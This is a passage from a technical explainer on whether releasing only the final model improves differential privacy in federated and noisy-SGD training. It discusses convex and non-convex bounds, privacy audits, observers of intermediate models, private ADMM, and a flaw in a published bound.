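μ = (g/s) · √( (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) ).

For a small enough learning rate, no smaller μ is valid for all such losses. With c = 0.99, μ never exceeds 14.1 g/s, which composition reaches after 199 rounds. As c approaches 1, the formula tends to √T · g/s, the same bound that composition gives.

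Bok and colleagues compared the bounds using a regularised logistic regression for MNIST digits, with 40 batches per pass. Every ε is for δ = 10⁻⁵ and measures privacy for single examples.

| Passes | Composition, fixed order | Ye and Shokri | Bok and colleagues | Composition, secret random batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.51 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 49.88 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| 200 | 83.83 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 10.11 |

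The drop from 83.83 to 7.58 overstates the benefit of late release, because a trainer who publishes every model can still choose batches at random and keep the choice secret. Compared with that option, late release lowers ε by a quarter after 200 passes and by only 2% after 50. Accuracy on test images was almost the same with either kind of batch. In the shorter runs, the main advantage of late release is that the batch order can be public.

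These runs took 2,000 to 8,000 steps. Here 1/(ηm) is 10,000 steps, so even the longest run ended before the plateau. Test accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 91.4% between 50 and 200 passes, so there was also little reason to train much longer.

### From gradients to clipped client updates

These theorems concern gradient steps, but their proofs need only a contractive map and a limit on how much one participant can change it. For client-level privacy, the map is a whole round of DP-FedAvg:

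ψ(w) = w + Σₖ vₖūₖ(w)/(qW).

The ratio g/s is 1/z by the definition of the noise multiplier. If every round were contractive, the divergence for a client that joined once, with k noisy rounds before release, would be at most a/(2kz²). Under replacement adjacency, g doubles, so the bound is four times as large.

In convex training with a small enough learning rate, every local step is contractive, so any number of them in sequence is too. The average of several clients' trained models is therefore also a contractive function of the model they started from.

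However, clipping can break it. In this example, the model has two parameters, x and y, and a client has the convex loss 5x² + y²/2, whose gradient is (10x, y). The client takes one local step with η = 0.1. The table shows the results for two starting models, with and without clipping at S = 0.1.

| | Start at (0.4, 3) | Start at (1.2, 5) | Distance between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (0.4, 3) | (1.2, 5) | 2.15 |
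| After an unclipped step | (0, 2.7) | (0, 4.5) | 1.80 |
| After a clipped step | (0.32, 2.94) | (1.108, 4.962) | 2.17 |

Clipping shortens the longer update more, so the distance increases slightly instead of decreasing. The theorems don't allow any increase. Altschuler and Talwar likewise note that clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any convex loss, so the bounds that level off don't apply. Generalised linear models, such as two-class logistic regression, are an exception.

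Other parts of a federated system can also violate the theorems' assumptions. With a fixed denominator, the server takes a longer step when more clients participate than expected, and that step may be too long to be contractive. The theorems also assume the same noise level in both runs, but a clipping bound that adapts to the clients' updates makes the noise depend on the data. Altschuler and Talwar list adaptive learning rates as an open problem because early gradients then affect the size of all later steps.

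One way to keep the contraction is to choose S large enough that clipping never happens. If no gradient is longer than L, then E local steps change the model by at most EηL, so S = EηL is enough. This S may be much larger than the typical update length, and the noise grows with it.

Clipping inside the local steps works better, at least for logistic regression. Ye and Shokri limit the length of each input feature vector, clip each example's gradient before adding the regularisation gradient, and prove that these steps keep the required smoothness and strong convexity. They do this for single examples, but the method extends to clients. If replacing a client's data changes its clipped gradient by at most G in each local step, then E contractive steps can change its trained model by at most EηG. The server can use this limit to set the noise without clipping the update again.

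The gain could be large for a small consortium. The ten hospitals in the earlier example, which all joined 100 rounds, needed a noise multiplier of about 4.8 under composition. Suppose they train a regularised logistic regression this way, with 20 local steps per round and ηm = 0.01. Each round then shrinks distances to at most 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of their previous size. Putting c = 0.82 into the exact formula gives μ ≈ 3.2/z instead of 10/z, so a noise multiplier of about 1.5 is enough for the same ε and δ. This guarantee applies only to outsiders, because the hospitals receive every intermediate model.

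Sun and colleagues also treat a whole federated round as one map and apply shifted interpolation to it. They assume the clients' losses are smooth, which limits how much a round can increase the distance between two models but doesn't make the round contractive.

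## Whether hiding intermediate models helps for neural networks

The proofs for convex losses require that later rounds never push two models further apart, and neural networks don't satisfy that condition. No theorem can guarantee that releasing only the final model improves privacy for every loss function. Some theorems cover non-convex losses under extra conditions, but their bounds are far too large for models of realistic size. Attacks on the final model suggest that hiding the intermediate models probably improves privacy for a client that joins only some of the rounds, but not for one that joins all of them.

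### Why the convex proof fails

In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) bound how far apart a training step can push two models when the loss isn't convex. If the loss is β-smooth, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance between two models by at most 1 + ηβ, with or without clipping.

Two models can reach this limit near a local maximum of the loss. If the loss there is −βw²/2, its gradient is −βw, and a step takes w to (1 + ηβ)w. Models on opposite sides of the maximum move in opposite directions, however close together they started. With ηβ = 0.1, 100 steps could multiply the distance between them by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

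A round that amplifies a client's shift also amplifies the noise already in the model, but not the fresh noise it adds. In the one-parameter calculation, if every round multiplies distances by c > 1, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore never falls below √(1 − 1/c²) times its initial value. This lower bound is 42% of the initial value for c = 1.1 and 14% for c = 1.01.

Training a real network stretches distances in some directions and shrinks them in others, so releasing only the final model may still improve privacy even though the proof fails.

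### A loss that remembers every round

To rule out a general theorem, one needs a loss for which late release doesn't help at all. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructs one. The model is a single number, and its higher digits keep a running record of the evidence about one training example. The noisy sum of gradients from the latest round sits in the lower digits. In each round, the gradients do the following:

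1. They split the model into the nearest multiple of 10, which is the stored record, and a remainder v, which is the latest noisy sum.
2. They compute the evidence in v, which is ln(q · p₁(v)/p₀(v) + 1 − q). Here p₁ and p₀ are the probability densities of v with and without the example in the batch.
3. They multiply this value by 1,000, round it up to a multiple of 10 and add it to the record.
4. They remove the old remainder, which makes room for the next noisy sum.

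For example, let q = 0.1 and let the noise have standard deviation 1. A model at 120.8 has a record of 120 and a remainder of 0.8. The evidence is 0.034, which becomes 40 after scaling and rounding. Adding 40 to the record gives 160, so the next model is 160 plus a new noisy sum. Clipping would prevent a single gradient from making such a large jump, so the loss divides the jump among all the examples in the batch.

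The privacy loss of the whole run is the sum of the evidence over all rounds. Even an attacker who saw every intermediate model could do no better than compare this sum with a threshold. The attacker can recover the sum from the final model, up to rounding, so hiding the other models does not weaken the attack.

Annamalai checked this with 5,000 training runs on ten billion zeros and 5,000 on the same data with a single 1 added. The tests used 100 rounds with q = 0.1 and 1,024 rounds with q = 0.01. The attack used only the final model, yet the measured ε matched the composition bound at every level tested (1, 2, 4 and 10).

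This rules out any theorem guaranteeing a gain for all losses, though particular losses may still allow one. A positive result therefore has to assume something that this loss lacks. Annamalai leaves open whether an attacker can extract as much from networks with standard activation functions and the usual cross-entropy loss, which may have helpful properties not yet identified.

### Attacks on ordinary networks

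Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested standard networks in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Like the earlier tests of shuffling, theirs was a privacy audit, which uses an attacker's error rates to calculate a lower bound on ε. Earlier audits of final models inserted a mislabelled image into the training data and measured the model's loss on it. Such an image doesn't always produce a gradient of the maximum length, and the loss is only an indirect sign that the image was in the training data.

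Cebere and colleagues instead directly inserted a gradient, fixed before training, that had the maximum length and pointed along a single parameter. The attacker knew the starting model and which examples were in each batch, and measured how far that parameter had moved by the end of training. Because the attacker knew the batches, sampling gave no protection, and any privacy gain had to come from hiding the intermediate models.

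Every test inserted the gradient 250 times, but the number of ordinary steps between insertions varied. Composition gives the same ε in all three cases because it counts only the insertions. The last column comes from the one-parameter calculation, not from measurement. It uses a noise level where composition gives ε = 4.38 for δ = 10⁻⁵ and assumes that the other gradients don't react to the insertion.

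| Gradient inserted | Total steps | Measured lower bound | ε if nothing else reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | Matched the composition bound | 4.38 |
| Every 5th step | 1,250 | Below the composition bound | 1.76 |
| Every 25th step | 6,250 | Further below | 0.73 |

The tests with insertions at every step covered two image classifiers and a small 68-parameter network that predicted house prices. In the image classifiers, the attacker could use any parameter, because the genuine gradients were spread over so many parameters that they hardly disturbed the chosen one. In the small network, the attacker first had to simulate training to find the parameter that moved least.

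These results are discouraging for a hospital that joins every round. Releasing only the final model helped with regularised logistic regression because the loss kept pulling the model back, which erased old contributions. In a large network there may be nothing to pull a given parameter back, in which case the hospital's contributions add up as composition assumes. The inserted gradient is artificial, but client-level privacy has to cover any update of length up to S, including one that points along a single parameter.

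For the less frequent insertions, the gap could mean that hiding the intermediate models helps or that the attack was too weak. An inserted gradient might influence the genuine gradients that follow, and this attack did not use that influence. Cebere and colleagues therefore designed a loss that makes the influence as strong as they could. The loss has a threshold halfway between the expected models with and without the inserted gradient, and all later gradients push the model away from that threshold.

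In units of the clipping bound, the inserted gradient shifts the sum of gradients by 1, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the other B examples in a batch can together push the sum by up to B. With σ = 1 and B = 16, an observer who checks which side of the threshold the model is on after the first step can correctly guess whether the gradient was inserted 69% of the time. The later pushes of 16 are much larger than the noise, so they keep the model on its side and the observer's accuracy stays at 69%. Without the pushes, 24 more noisy steps would reduce it to 54%.

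The tests ran for 25 steps with batches of 1 to 16. When batches were large relative to the noise, the measured ε stayed at its first-step value, so releasing only the final model gave no privacy gain. With small batches, ε fell, then levelled off above zero. In the convex case, the bound for an early contribution keeps falling towards zero, but the levelling off shows that this cannot be guaranteed for all non-convex losses. The initial fall is weaker evidence, because a better-designed loss might have preserved more of the early contribution.

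Cebere and colleagues note that Annamalai's construction also assumes large batches relative to the noise. Federated training on phones easily meets this assumption. Google's keyboard training runs with 6,500 phones per round had a noise multiplier of about 7, so the other phones could in principle push the model about 900 times as far as one standard deviation of the noise. Real phones wouldn't coordinate their updates to preserve one client's contribution, but a guarantee that holds for all losses has to cover that case.

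### Bounds that hold under extra conditions

One way to get a bound for non-convex losses is to confine the model to a limited region. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, assume that the trainer moves the model back into a convex set of diameter D after every step. The loss doesn't have to be convex or smooth, but they assume that gradients have length at most C and that each example enters a batch with probability p.

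Before a step's noise, the models from two runs can be at most D + 2ηC apart, whatever the loss. Let θ be the δ that the exact Gaussian formula gives for the chosen ε and a signal-to-noise ratio of (D + 2ηC)/σ, where σ is now the noise added to each parameter of the model. If δₜ is the bound after t steps, then

δₜ ≤ (1 − p)θ · δₜ₋₁ + pθ.

With probability 1 − p, the example is not in the batch, and the noise reduces the existing difference by the factor θ. With probability p, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the two runs become completely distinguishable before the noise. The bound never exceeds

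pθ / (1 − (1 − p)θ),

however long training continues.

One of their numerical examples has D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, σ = 1 and p = 0.001. For ε = 3, θ is about 0.58 and the limit on δ is about 0.0014. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁵ raises ε to about 11, which is already a weak guarantee, even though the region is only three times as wide as the noise in one parameter.

The bound is useless for a large model. The private Reddit model had noise of σ = 0.003 per parameter and a clipping bound of 15. Even if the region were no wider than a single clipped update, D/σ would be 5,000 and ε would exceed 12 million, whereas composition gives an ε of 4.6 for the same training run.

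This theorem is compatible with Annamalai's counterexample, and applies to it if the trainer confines the model to a bounded region. The counterexample's loss function multiplies the evidence by 1,000 before storing it, so recording a privacy loss of 4 requires a region about 4,000 wide, while the noise is about 1. At that ratio, the theorem's bound guarantees almost no privacy. Asoodeh and Diaz also analyse training with a regularisation penalty instead of a confined region, but it is unclear whether that bound levels off.

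Chien and Li add an assumption about the gradients, which lets them use the noise from many steps. For smooth losses, the distance between two models grows by a factor of at most c = 1 + ηβ per step. As in Altschuler and Talwar's convex proof, the noise of the last R steps has to hide both the differing example and an initial distance of up to D. If every step uses all n examples, the Rényi divergence of order a is at most

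(a/σ²) · [ R(2ηC/n)² + D²/(c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … + c⁻²ᴿ) ].

The denominator measures how much the noise of the R steps helps. In the convex case, c = 1, it equals R and grows without limit, but when c > 1 it never exceeds 1/(c² − 1), because later steps magnify any distance that the earlier noise did not hide. This bound is about 4.8 for c = 1.1 and 50 for c = 1.01.

This makes a large practical difference. With D = 1, C = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the formula improves on composition after about 200,000 steps in the convex case and after about a billion steps when c = 1.1.

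Taking several local steps per round would make the problem worse. If each client takes 20 local steps with ηβ = 0.1, one round could multiply distances by up to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and the denominator would then be at most 0.02. Clipping is not an obstacle here, unlike in the convex case, because shortening updates to a fixed maximum length never increases the distance between them.

Smoothness isn't strictly necessary. Chien and Li prove a similar bound for losses whose gradient is Hölder continuous, which means that

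‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖^λ

for some constant L and some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 this is ordinary smoothness. A smaller λ allows a gradient that changes infinitely steeply at a point, such as |w|^(1/3) at zero, but not one that jumps.

Annamalai's loss lacks this continuity because its gradient jumps whenever the stored record rounds to a different multiple of 10. The gradient of Cebere and colleagues' loss jumps at the threshold. Replacing each jump with a very steep slope would satisfy the assumption, but L would then be so large that the bound would allow nearly all of the leakage.

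Networks with the popular ReLU activation also have gradients that jump, since a ReLU's slope switches from 0 to 1. Chien and Li estimated Hölder constants for a small two-layer network but don't claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general. They expect the constants to be large when the analysis treats all the weights as one long vector, and suggest analysing each layer separately. Their bound also doesn't improve on composition early in training.

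Another approach is to change the training algorithm to a zeroth-order method, which doesn't compute gradients. It evaluates the loss at w + ξu and w − ξu, for a random direction u and a small distance ξ, and moves along u by an amount based on the difference. This saves a lot of memory, and researchers have used private versions, analysed by composition, to fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion parameters.

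Those versions add noise only along u, because a step can reveal something new only in that direction. This isn't enough when only the final model is released, since the models from two runs may already differ in other directions. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore adds a little noise in all directions too. It also uses K perpendicular directions per step and confines the model to a ball. Its theorem assumes that each example's loss is smooth and has a limited slope.

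A step that moves the model in only K of its d directions usually stretches distances very little. Some random draws may stretch them more, so the proof adds the probability of such a draw to δ. For strongly convex losses, the privacy loss levels off after about MRn√d/(KΔ) steps, up to a constant, where M is the smoothness constant, R the radius of the ball and Δ the clipping bound for the loss differences. With M = R = Δ = 1, 10,000 examples, a billion parameters and K = 1,000, that is about 316,000 steps, each with 2,000 loss evaluations per example. For non-convex losses, the bound has no simple formula and requires numerical optimisation. Chien and colleagues write that the method isn't ready for fine-tuning language models.

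For a neural network trained with ordinary federated averaging, composition therefore gives the smallest ε a developer can prove, even if nobody outside the server sees an intermediate model.

### The linear heuristic

A developer may still want a realistic estimate of how much the final model reveals. The linear heuristic calculates ε as if the loss were linear. The gradients then don't depend on the current model, so the updates and the noise add up, as in the one-parameter example.

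Annamalai explains that, in this case, releasing only the last of T models is exactly equivalent to a single release with noise of standard deviation z√T, in which the participant shifts the result by the number of rounds it joined. That number follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability q.

With 1,000 rounds, q = 0.01 and z = 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.32, while Bu and colleagues' approximation for composition gives about 0.41. The heuristic predicts a large gain from releasing only the final model mainly when the noise is weak. If the client joins every round, it predicts no gain, which agrees with Cebere and colleagues' audit.

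In realistic training, known attacks have revealed less than the heuristic predicts, so it is a reasonable target for anyone trying to prove a better bound or build a stronger attack. It can still underestimate leakage, because some losses leak more than a linear one. Annamalai's loss leaks as much as composition allows. In Cebere and colleagues' example with σ = 1 and B = 16, the heuristic predicts a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 after 25 steps, but the model still leaks as much as a ratio of 1 would.

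Even simple regularisation can make the heuristic underestimate ε. Suppose training has two rounds with q = 0.01 and z = 1, and the penalty is so strong that it resets the model to zero at the start of the second round. The final model then contains only the second round's contribution and noise, and its exact ε is 0.20 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The heuristic gives 0.16 because it also includes the first round's noise, which the reset erased.

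This failure is fragile, because the reset erases the first round's contribution along with its noise. With 100 such rounds, the heuristic gives about 0.4 while the exact value remains 0.20, so the heuristic overestimates, which is the safe direction. But a developer can't easily tell in advance whether it will overestimate or underestimate for a given network.

### Auditing whole clients

Auditors can insert a chosen gradient more easily in a client-level audit than in an example-level one, because they can add an artificial client that sends the desired update, whereas they would normally have to find an example that produces it. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, use artificial clients to audit a model during its only training run, since repeating a federated run that takes days or weeks is rarely practical.

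The artificial clients, called canaries, send updates in random directions. In a model with many parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular. With the Reddit model's 1.35 million parameters, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically around 0.0009, where 0 means perpendicular. Many canaries can therefore take part in one run with little interference. The auditor then measures how closely the trained model aligns with each canary's direction and compares this with the alignment expected for unused random directions. A clearer separation between the two gives a higher estimate of ε.

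An auditor can make the comparison in every round to get an estimate for an attacker who sees every model, or only at the end to get one for an attacker who sees only the last model. Andrew and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct for the Gaussian mechanism, and they test several kinds of attacker on standard federated datasets. According to Annamalai, the measured leakage from the final model was below the theoretical bound, as in several non-federated audits.

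Such a gap can arise even when the intermediate models aren't hidden. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, audited individual rounds of federated training with specially crafted examples. In realistic settings, the measured ε per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical bound. Hiding the intermediate models can't explain a gap within a single round. The more likely reason is that a realistic attacker can't produce the worst case that the bound has to cover.

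A low audit result can also reflect a weak attack. In Cebere and colleagues' tests with insertions at every step, the older attack, based on a mislabelled image, found much less leakage than composition allows. That result alone would have suggested a large privacy gain from releasing only the final model, but the attack using an inserted gradient showed that there was none. Random canaries would similarly miss most of the leakage from Annamalai's loss, which erases each contribution and keeps only a coded record of it.

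An audit can also report a low ε because its statistical analysis is weak. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, the auditor includes each of many test examples in the training data with probability 1/2, then guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not. This method works whether the attacker sees all the intermediate models or only the last. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* analyses the same kind of experiment differently and can obtain significantly tighter estimates.

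The number of training runs limits the lower bound on ε that even a perfect attack can establish. Suppose an auditor trains 100 models, flips a coin each time to decide whether a client takes part, and then guesses correctly every time. With δ = 0, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) per run. At 95% confidence, 100 correct guesses therefore show only that ε is at least about 3.5, even if the final model completely reveals whether the client took part.

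## Who can see the intermediate models in federated training

Releasing only the final model requires keeping every intermediate model secret, but federated averaging sends the current model to a new group of clients in every round. In the paper that introduced amplification by iteration, Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their secrecy assumption rules out sharing intermediate updates, which they describe as "a standard step in federated learning".

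The extra privacy from releasing only the final model depends on nobody learning an intermediate model. Unlike the privacy gained from random sampling, it doesn't require participation to be secret. An eavesdropper who sees which phones connect but can't decrypt what they receive therefore learns no more than a recipient of the final model. The requirement fails for participants, who have to decrypt the intermediate models to train them.

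### What each observer can learn

Suppose a phone takes part only in round 500 of 1,000, and every observer knows this. The noise multiplier is 1 and δ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The third column assumes a linear loss, for which updates and noise add together.

| Observer | Models it sees | ε for a linear loss | ε provable for a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that receives only noisy sums | All | 5.2 | 5.2 |
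| Phone that also joined rounds 500 and 501 | Those just before and just after the contribution | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Phone that joined rounds 400 and 700 | Those at the start of the two rounds | 0.24 | 5.2 |
| Recipient of the final model | The last one | 0.13 | 5.2 |

A phone that joined rounds 400 and 700 can subtract one model from the other. The difference contains the contribution from round 500 and the noise of 300 rounds, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√300. For someone who receives only the final model, the same contribution is mixed with the noise of all 1,000 rounds, and the ratio falls to 1/√1,000. For a neural network, these ratios are only estimates, because no theorem guarantees that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy for every loss function.

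No differential privacy guarantee holds against a server that sees raw updates. If the server receives only noisy sums through secure aggregation, the composition bound applies to it, as it does to a hospital that joins every round.

Many phones receive only one or two models each, but an attacker may control more than one phone. Training the Brazilian Portuguese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round from an estimated 16.6 million. If all phones were equally likely to take part, an attacker with about 1,800 of them would see the models from half the rounds, and one with about 12,000 would see 99%. For an attacker who sees half, the last model seen before a contribution and the first seen after it would be only three rounds apart on average.

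An organisation that quotes an ε calculated for releasing only the final model assumes that no recipient can obtain an earlier model from a participant. This is hard to guarantee for a keyboard model, because the people who receive the final version often own the phones that trained it.

### Publishing several models or their average

In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) study how the privacy loss depends on which models the trainer releases. They compare runs of regularised linear regression, with one pass over the data, on two datasets that differ in a single record. They approximate training by a continuous random process in which the model has a normal distribution at every moment, so the Rényi divergence between the two runs has an explicit formula. After the step that uses the differing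 record, both runs follow the same update rule, and the difference between their means shrinks.

For an observer who sees J models, the analysis joins the models into one long vector and compares its distribution under the two datasets. A proposed shortcut ignores any model released before the training step that uses the record, because that model's distribution is the same under both datasets. The shortcut can understate the leakage. Suppose each step adds noise of size 1, and the record shifts the model by 1 in step 101. The model after step 101 contains the noise from all 101 steps, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√101, or about 0.1. An observer who also has the model after step 100 can subtract it, which leaves only the noise from step 101 and raises the ratio to 1.

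If training uses a record only once, an observer can learn everything the released models reveal about it from the last model released before its use and the first one released after. Training computes later models from that first one without using the record again, so they reveal nothing more about it. This follows from the post-processing property of differential privacy and holds for neural networks too, as long as each round's noise is fresh and training carries over no other information about the record. Publishing many checkpoints late in training therefore reveals no more about an early contributor than publishing only the first of them. It does affect the privacy of clients who contribute between two checkpoints.

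In a simulation by Lin and colleagues with 1,000 features and 1,500 records, the estimated privacy loss of the latest model rose at first and then levelled off. It was below Ye and Shokri's bound for clipped training with similar prediction error. But Lin and colleagues only conjecture that their approximation matches the distribution of real training. They also chose the differing records from the existing dataset and didn't clip gradients, so the result is an estimate for that dataset and doesn't guarantee privacy for every possible record.

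Lin and colleagues also derive a formula for releasing an average of several models. Averaging can let an observer learn more about early contributors. Suppose training runs for 100 rounds with a linear loss and a public starting model, and a client joins once and shifts the model by as much as one round's noise. The final model has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.10 whichever round the client joined. For the average of all 100 models, the ratio is 0.17 if the client joined in the first round and 0.002 if it joined in the last. This is because an early contribution is present in nearly all of the averaged models, while noise added in later rounds is present in fewer of them.

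Under composition, the stated guarantee already covers all the models together, so it holds no matter who sees the intermediate ones. Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling Scraps*, use this to improve private models with no extra privacy loss, apart from tuning. One of their methods averages the last k checkpoints during training and continues from the average. On next-word prediction for Stack Overflow posts, it reached 22.74% accuracy at ε = 8.2, a relative gain of about 2% over the previous best. On CIFAR-10 images, it reached 57.51% at ε = 1, a relative gain of 2.7%.

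The last few checkpoints of a single training run can also be used to estimate how much the privacy noise affects a prediction. The usual method is to train several models independently, but each run adds to the privacy loss. On the Stack Overflow dataset, the confidence intervals from independent runs were always within a factor of two of those from a single run's checkpoints.

A developer could average several models from a run in secret and publish only the average. But a theorem about the last model of an ordinary run doesn't cover this procedure. When training continues from an average, each new model depends on several earlier ones, so the privacy analysis has to account for all of them.

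### Hiding models from clients and from the server

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the 2019 survey by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, describes two ways of hiding intermediate models. One uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory other software can't read. The environment can also give a remote party proof of which program it is running, called attestation. The server would check this proof and then send the model encrypted so that only the protected program can read it. The program would train the model and encrypt the update before it leaves the protected memory.

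Many phones lack the hardware for a protected environment, and where one exists, it may have too little memory or computing power for training. Hospitals can more easily buy suitable servers, but each hospital has physical access to its own server, so the hardware has to resist tampering by the hospital itself.

The other way to hide the model from clients is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The server encrypts the model with a key that only it holds, and clients compute encrypted updates without decrypting the model. According to Kairouz and colleagues, this is very slow for deep networks. The system must also force the server to combine the updates before decrypting them, because otherwise the server could read each client's update. Clipping is difficult too, because it requires comparing the length of an encrypted update with S, and comparisons take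 a lot of computation under homomorphic encryption.

Both methods hide the models from clients but not from the server. To hide them from the server too, the server's part of the training could also run in a trusted execution environment that releases only the final model. With encryption, the clients could each hold a share of the key, or a third party could hold the whole key. Whoever holds the key would agree to decrypt only once. Protecting only the server's part of the training isn't enough if the server still sends readable models to the clients.

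Google's newer keyboard system, built by Daly and colleagues, trains on uploaded data in protected server hardware. The hardware hides the raw data from Google, and because training happens on the server, the system doesn't send intermediate models to phones. Uploading the data departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which data never leave the device. Phone users have to trust that the hardware protects its memory, that attestation works and that the approved program does what it should.

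The system's published guarantee holds even if the intermediate models are visible, because it comes from methods with correlated noise whose analysis covers every model. Releasing only the final model would also help less with these methods than with independent noise. They improve accuracy by making noise cancel across rounds, which leaves less noise in the final model to hide a client's contribution. With a linear loss, 1,024 rounds and a client that joins once, the final model's signal-to-noise ratio is 0.03/z with independent noise and 0.30/z with the binary tree, although both methods have the same composition bound of 1/z.

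### Private ADMM

Cyffers, Bellet and Basu (2023), in *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning*, give separate guarantees for different observers. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, splits one large optimisation problem into smaller ones that clients solve separately. Each client i keeps its own vector uᵢ alongside the shared model z. When it takes part, it does the following:

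1. It finds the vector xᵢ that minimises its own loss plus a penalty, ‖x − (2z − uᵢ)‖²/(2γ), for moving too far from 2z − uᵢ. A smaller γ makes this penalty stronger.
2. It moves uᵢ in the direction xᵢ − z and adds Gaussian noise.
3. It sends the change in uᵢ to the server, which adds up the changes, divides by the total number of clients n and updates z.

The guarantees are for whole clients and assume that no client's loss has a slope steeper than L. If client i takes part Kᵢ times, the Rényi divergence of order a for someone who sees its individual messages is at most

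8aKᵢL²γ²/σ².

For someone who sees only the final model after K rounds, it is at most

16aKL²γ²/(σ²n²),

as long as fewer than a fifth of the clients take part in each round and a isn't too large. The second bound is smaller because it combines many clients' noise and assumes secret random sampling. It still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the proof uses composition. Although Cyffers and colleagues state it for an outsider who sees only the final model, it doesn't benefit from the secrecy of the earlier ones.

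Their decentralised version, which has no server, does use amplification by iteration. One user updates the model and sends it to another user chosen at random, who does the same. Users see the model only when it reaches them and don't know its route in between. This makes late release partly possible, because a contribution may pass through many noisy steps before a particular user sees the model.

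With n users, the chance that the model first reaches a given user after exactly k steps is about (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(k−1). Amplification by iteration divides the divergence by k in that case. The average reduction factor is therefore

Σₖ (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(k−1) · (1/k) = ln n/(n − 1).

For 1,000 users this is about 0.007, so the divergence is roughly 145 times smaller than for someone who reads every message. Much of the remaining divergence comes from cases where the model reaches the curious user after only a few steps.

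Cyffers and colleagues state a bound equal to the one for individual messages multiplied by (ln n)/n. It holds only if each step adds enough noise for the averaging argument to work, and it covers what one user can learn, not what a group can learn by sharing observations. Only the weaker bound applies against an eavesdropper who sees all the messages. The decentralised version is also less accurate. When its user-to-user guarantee matches the centralised version's final-model guarantee, the leading term of its error bound is larger by a factor of √n, or about 32 for 1,000 users.

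The theory of ADMM behind these results covers convex losses, so it doesn't extend to neural networks.

### A claimed bound for non-convex federated averaging

Sun and colleagues claim that hiding the intermediate models is enough to stop the privacy loss from growing in federated averaging, even for non-convex losses. But their bound for constant learning rates fails for a simple linear loss.

In this version of federated averaging, all m clients join every round. Each client takes K local steps with learning rate η, clips its gradients to length V and adds noise of size σ to its parameters before uploading them. The privacy guarantee protects a single sample.

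In one round, changing the sample can move the average by up to 2ηVK/m. The averaged noise has size σ/√m, so the signal-to-noise ratio for one round is

r = 2ηVK/(σ√m).

If the losses are L-smooth, a round multiplies the distance between two models by at most c = (1 + ηL)^K. According to Sun and colleagues, the final model after T rounds is μ-Gaussian differentially private with

μ = r · √( (c + 1)/(c − 1) · (c^T − 1)/(c^T + 1) ).

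As T grows, this levels off at r√((c + 1)/(c − 1)). The formula gives the correct ratio for a one-parameter model in which every round multiplies all distances by exactly c, because each round then magnifies the earlier noise and the earlier contributions by the same factor. But smoothness only ensures that the factor is at most c. A round that leaves all distances unchanged also meets the assumption, and the formula then understates how much the final model leaks.

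A linear loss has this property. Suppose the sample's gradient in every local step is V if the sample has one value and −V if it has the other. The two runs then move apart by 2ηVK/m in every round. As in the one-parameter example, the signal-to-noise ratio after T rounds is r√T, which grows without limit as T increases. The table shows the claimed and actual values for 20 local steps with ηL = 0.01, which gives c ≈ 1.22.

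| Rounds | Claimed upper bound on μ | Actual μ for the linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | r |
| 2 | 1.407r | 1.414r |
| 10 | 2.77r | 3.16r |
| 100 | 3.18r | 10r |
| 1,000 | 3.18r | 31.6r |

With r = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the claimed bound gives ε = 4.1 after 100 rounds, but the actual value is 16.7.

A linear loss allows L = 0, which makes c equal to 1 and gives the formula the correct limit, r√T. But the counterexample also works if L has to be positive, because another client can have a loss with curvature L in a second parameter while the changed sample still affects only the first.

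The error in the proof comes from the weights in the shifted interpolation, which determine how much of the current difference each round's noise has to hide. Sun and colleagues define these weights as numbers between 0 and 1, but they ignore this restriction when they minimise the bound. For two rounds, their solution requires a first weight of

c(c + 1)/(c² + 1),

which is greater than 1 whenever c is. For c = 1.22 it is about 1.09.

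The first round's noise would therefore have to hide 109% of a contribution. This leaves a distance of −9%, which the calculation uses to reduce the amount the second round has to hide, but a distance can't be negative. With the correct sign, the second round has to hide 111% of one round's contribution instead of 89%, and the total is worse than under composition. If the weights stay between 0 and 1, the best choice is 1 in every round, since postponing any part of the difference only lets it grow. This gives μ = r√T, the ordinary composition bound.

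The same problem affects their bound for learning rates that fall within each round but start again at the same value in the next. Their bounds for learning rates that keep falling from round to round are sound, but they don't need late release. If the learning rate in round t is η/t and the noise stays the same, composition gives

μ = r√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²),

which is always below 1.29r. This is even smaller than their limit of 1.41r, and it holds for someone who sees every model. The privacy loss levels off because later updates are small compared with the noise.

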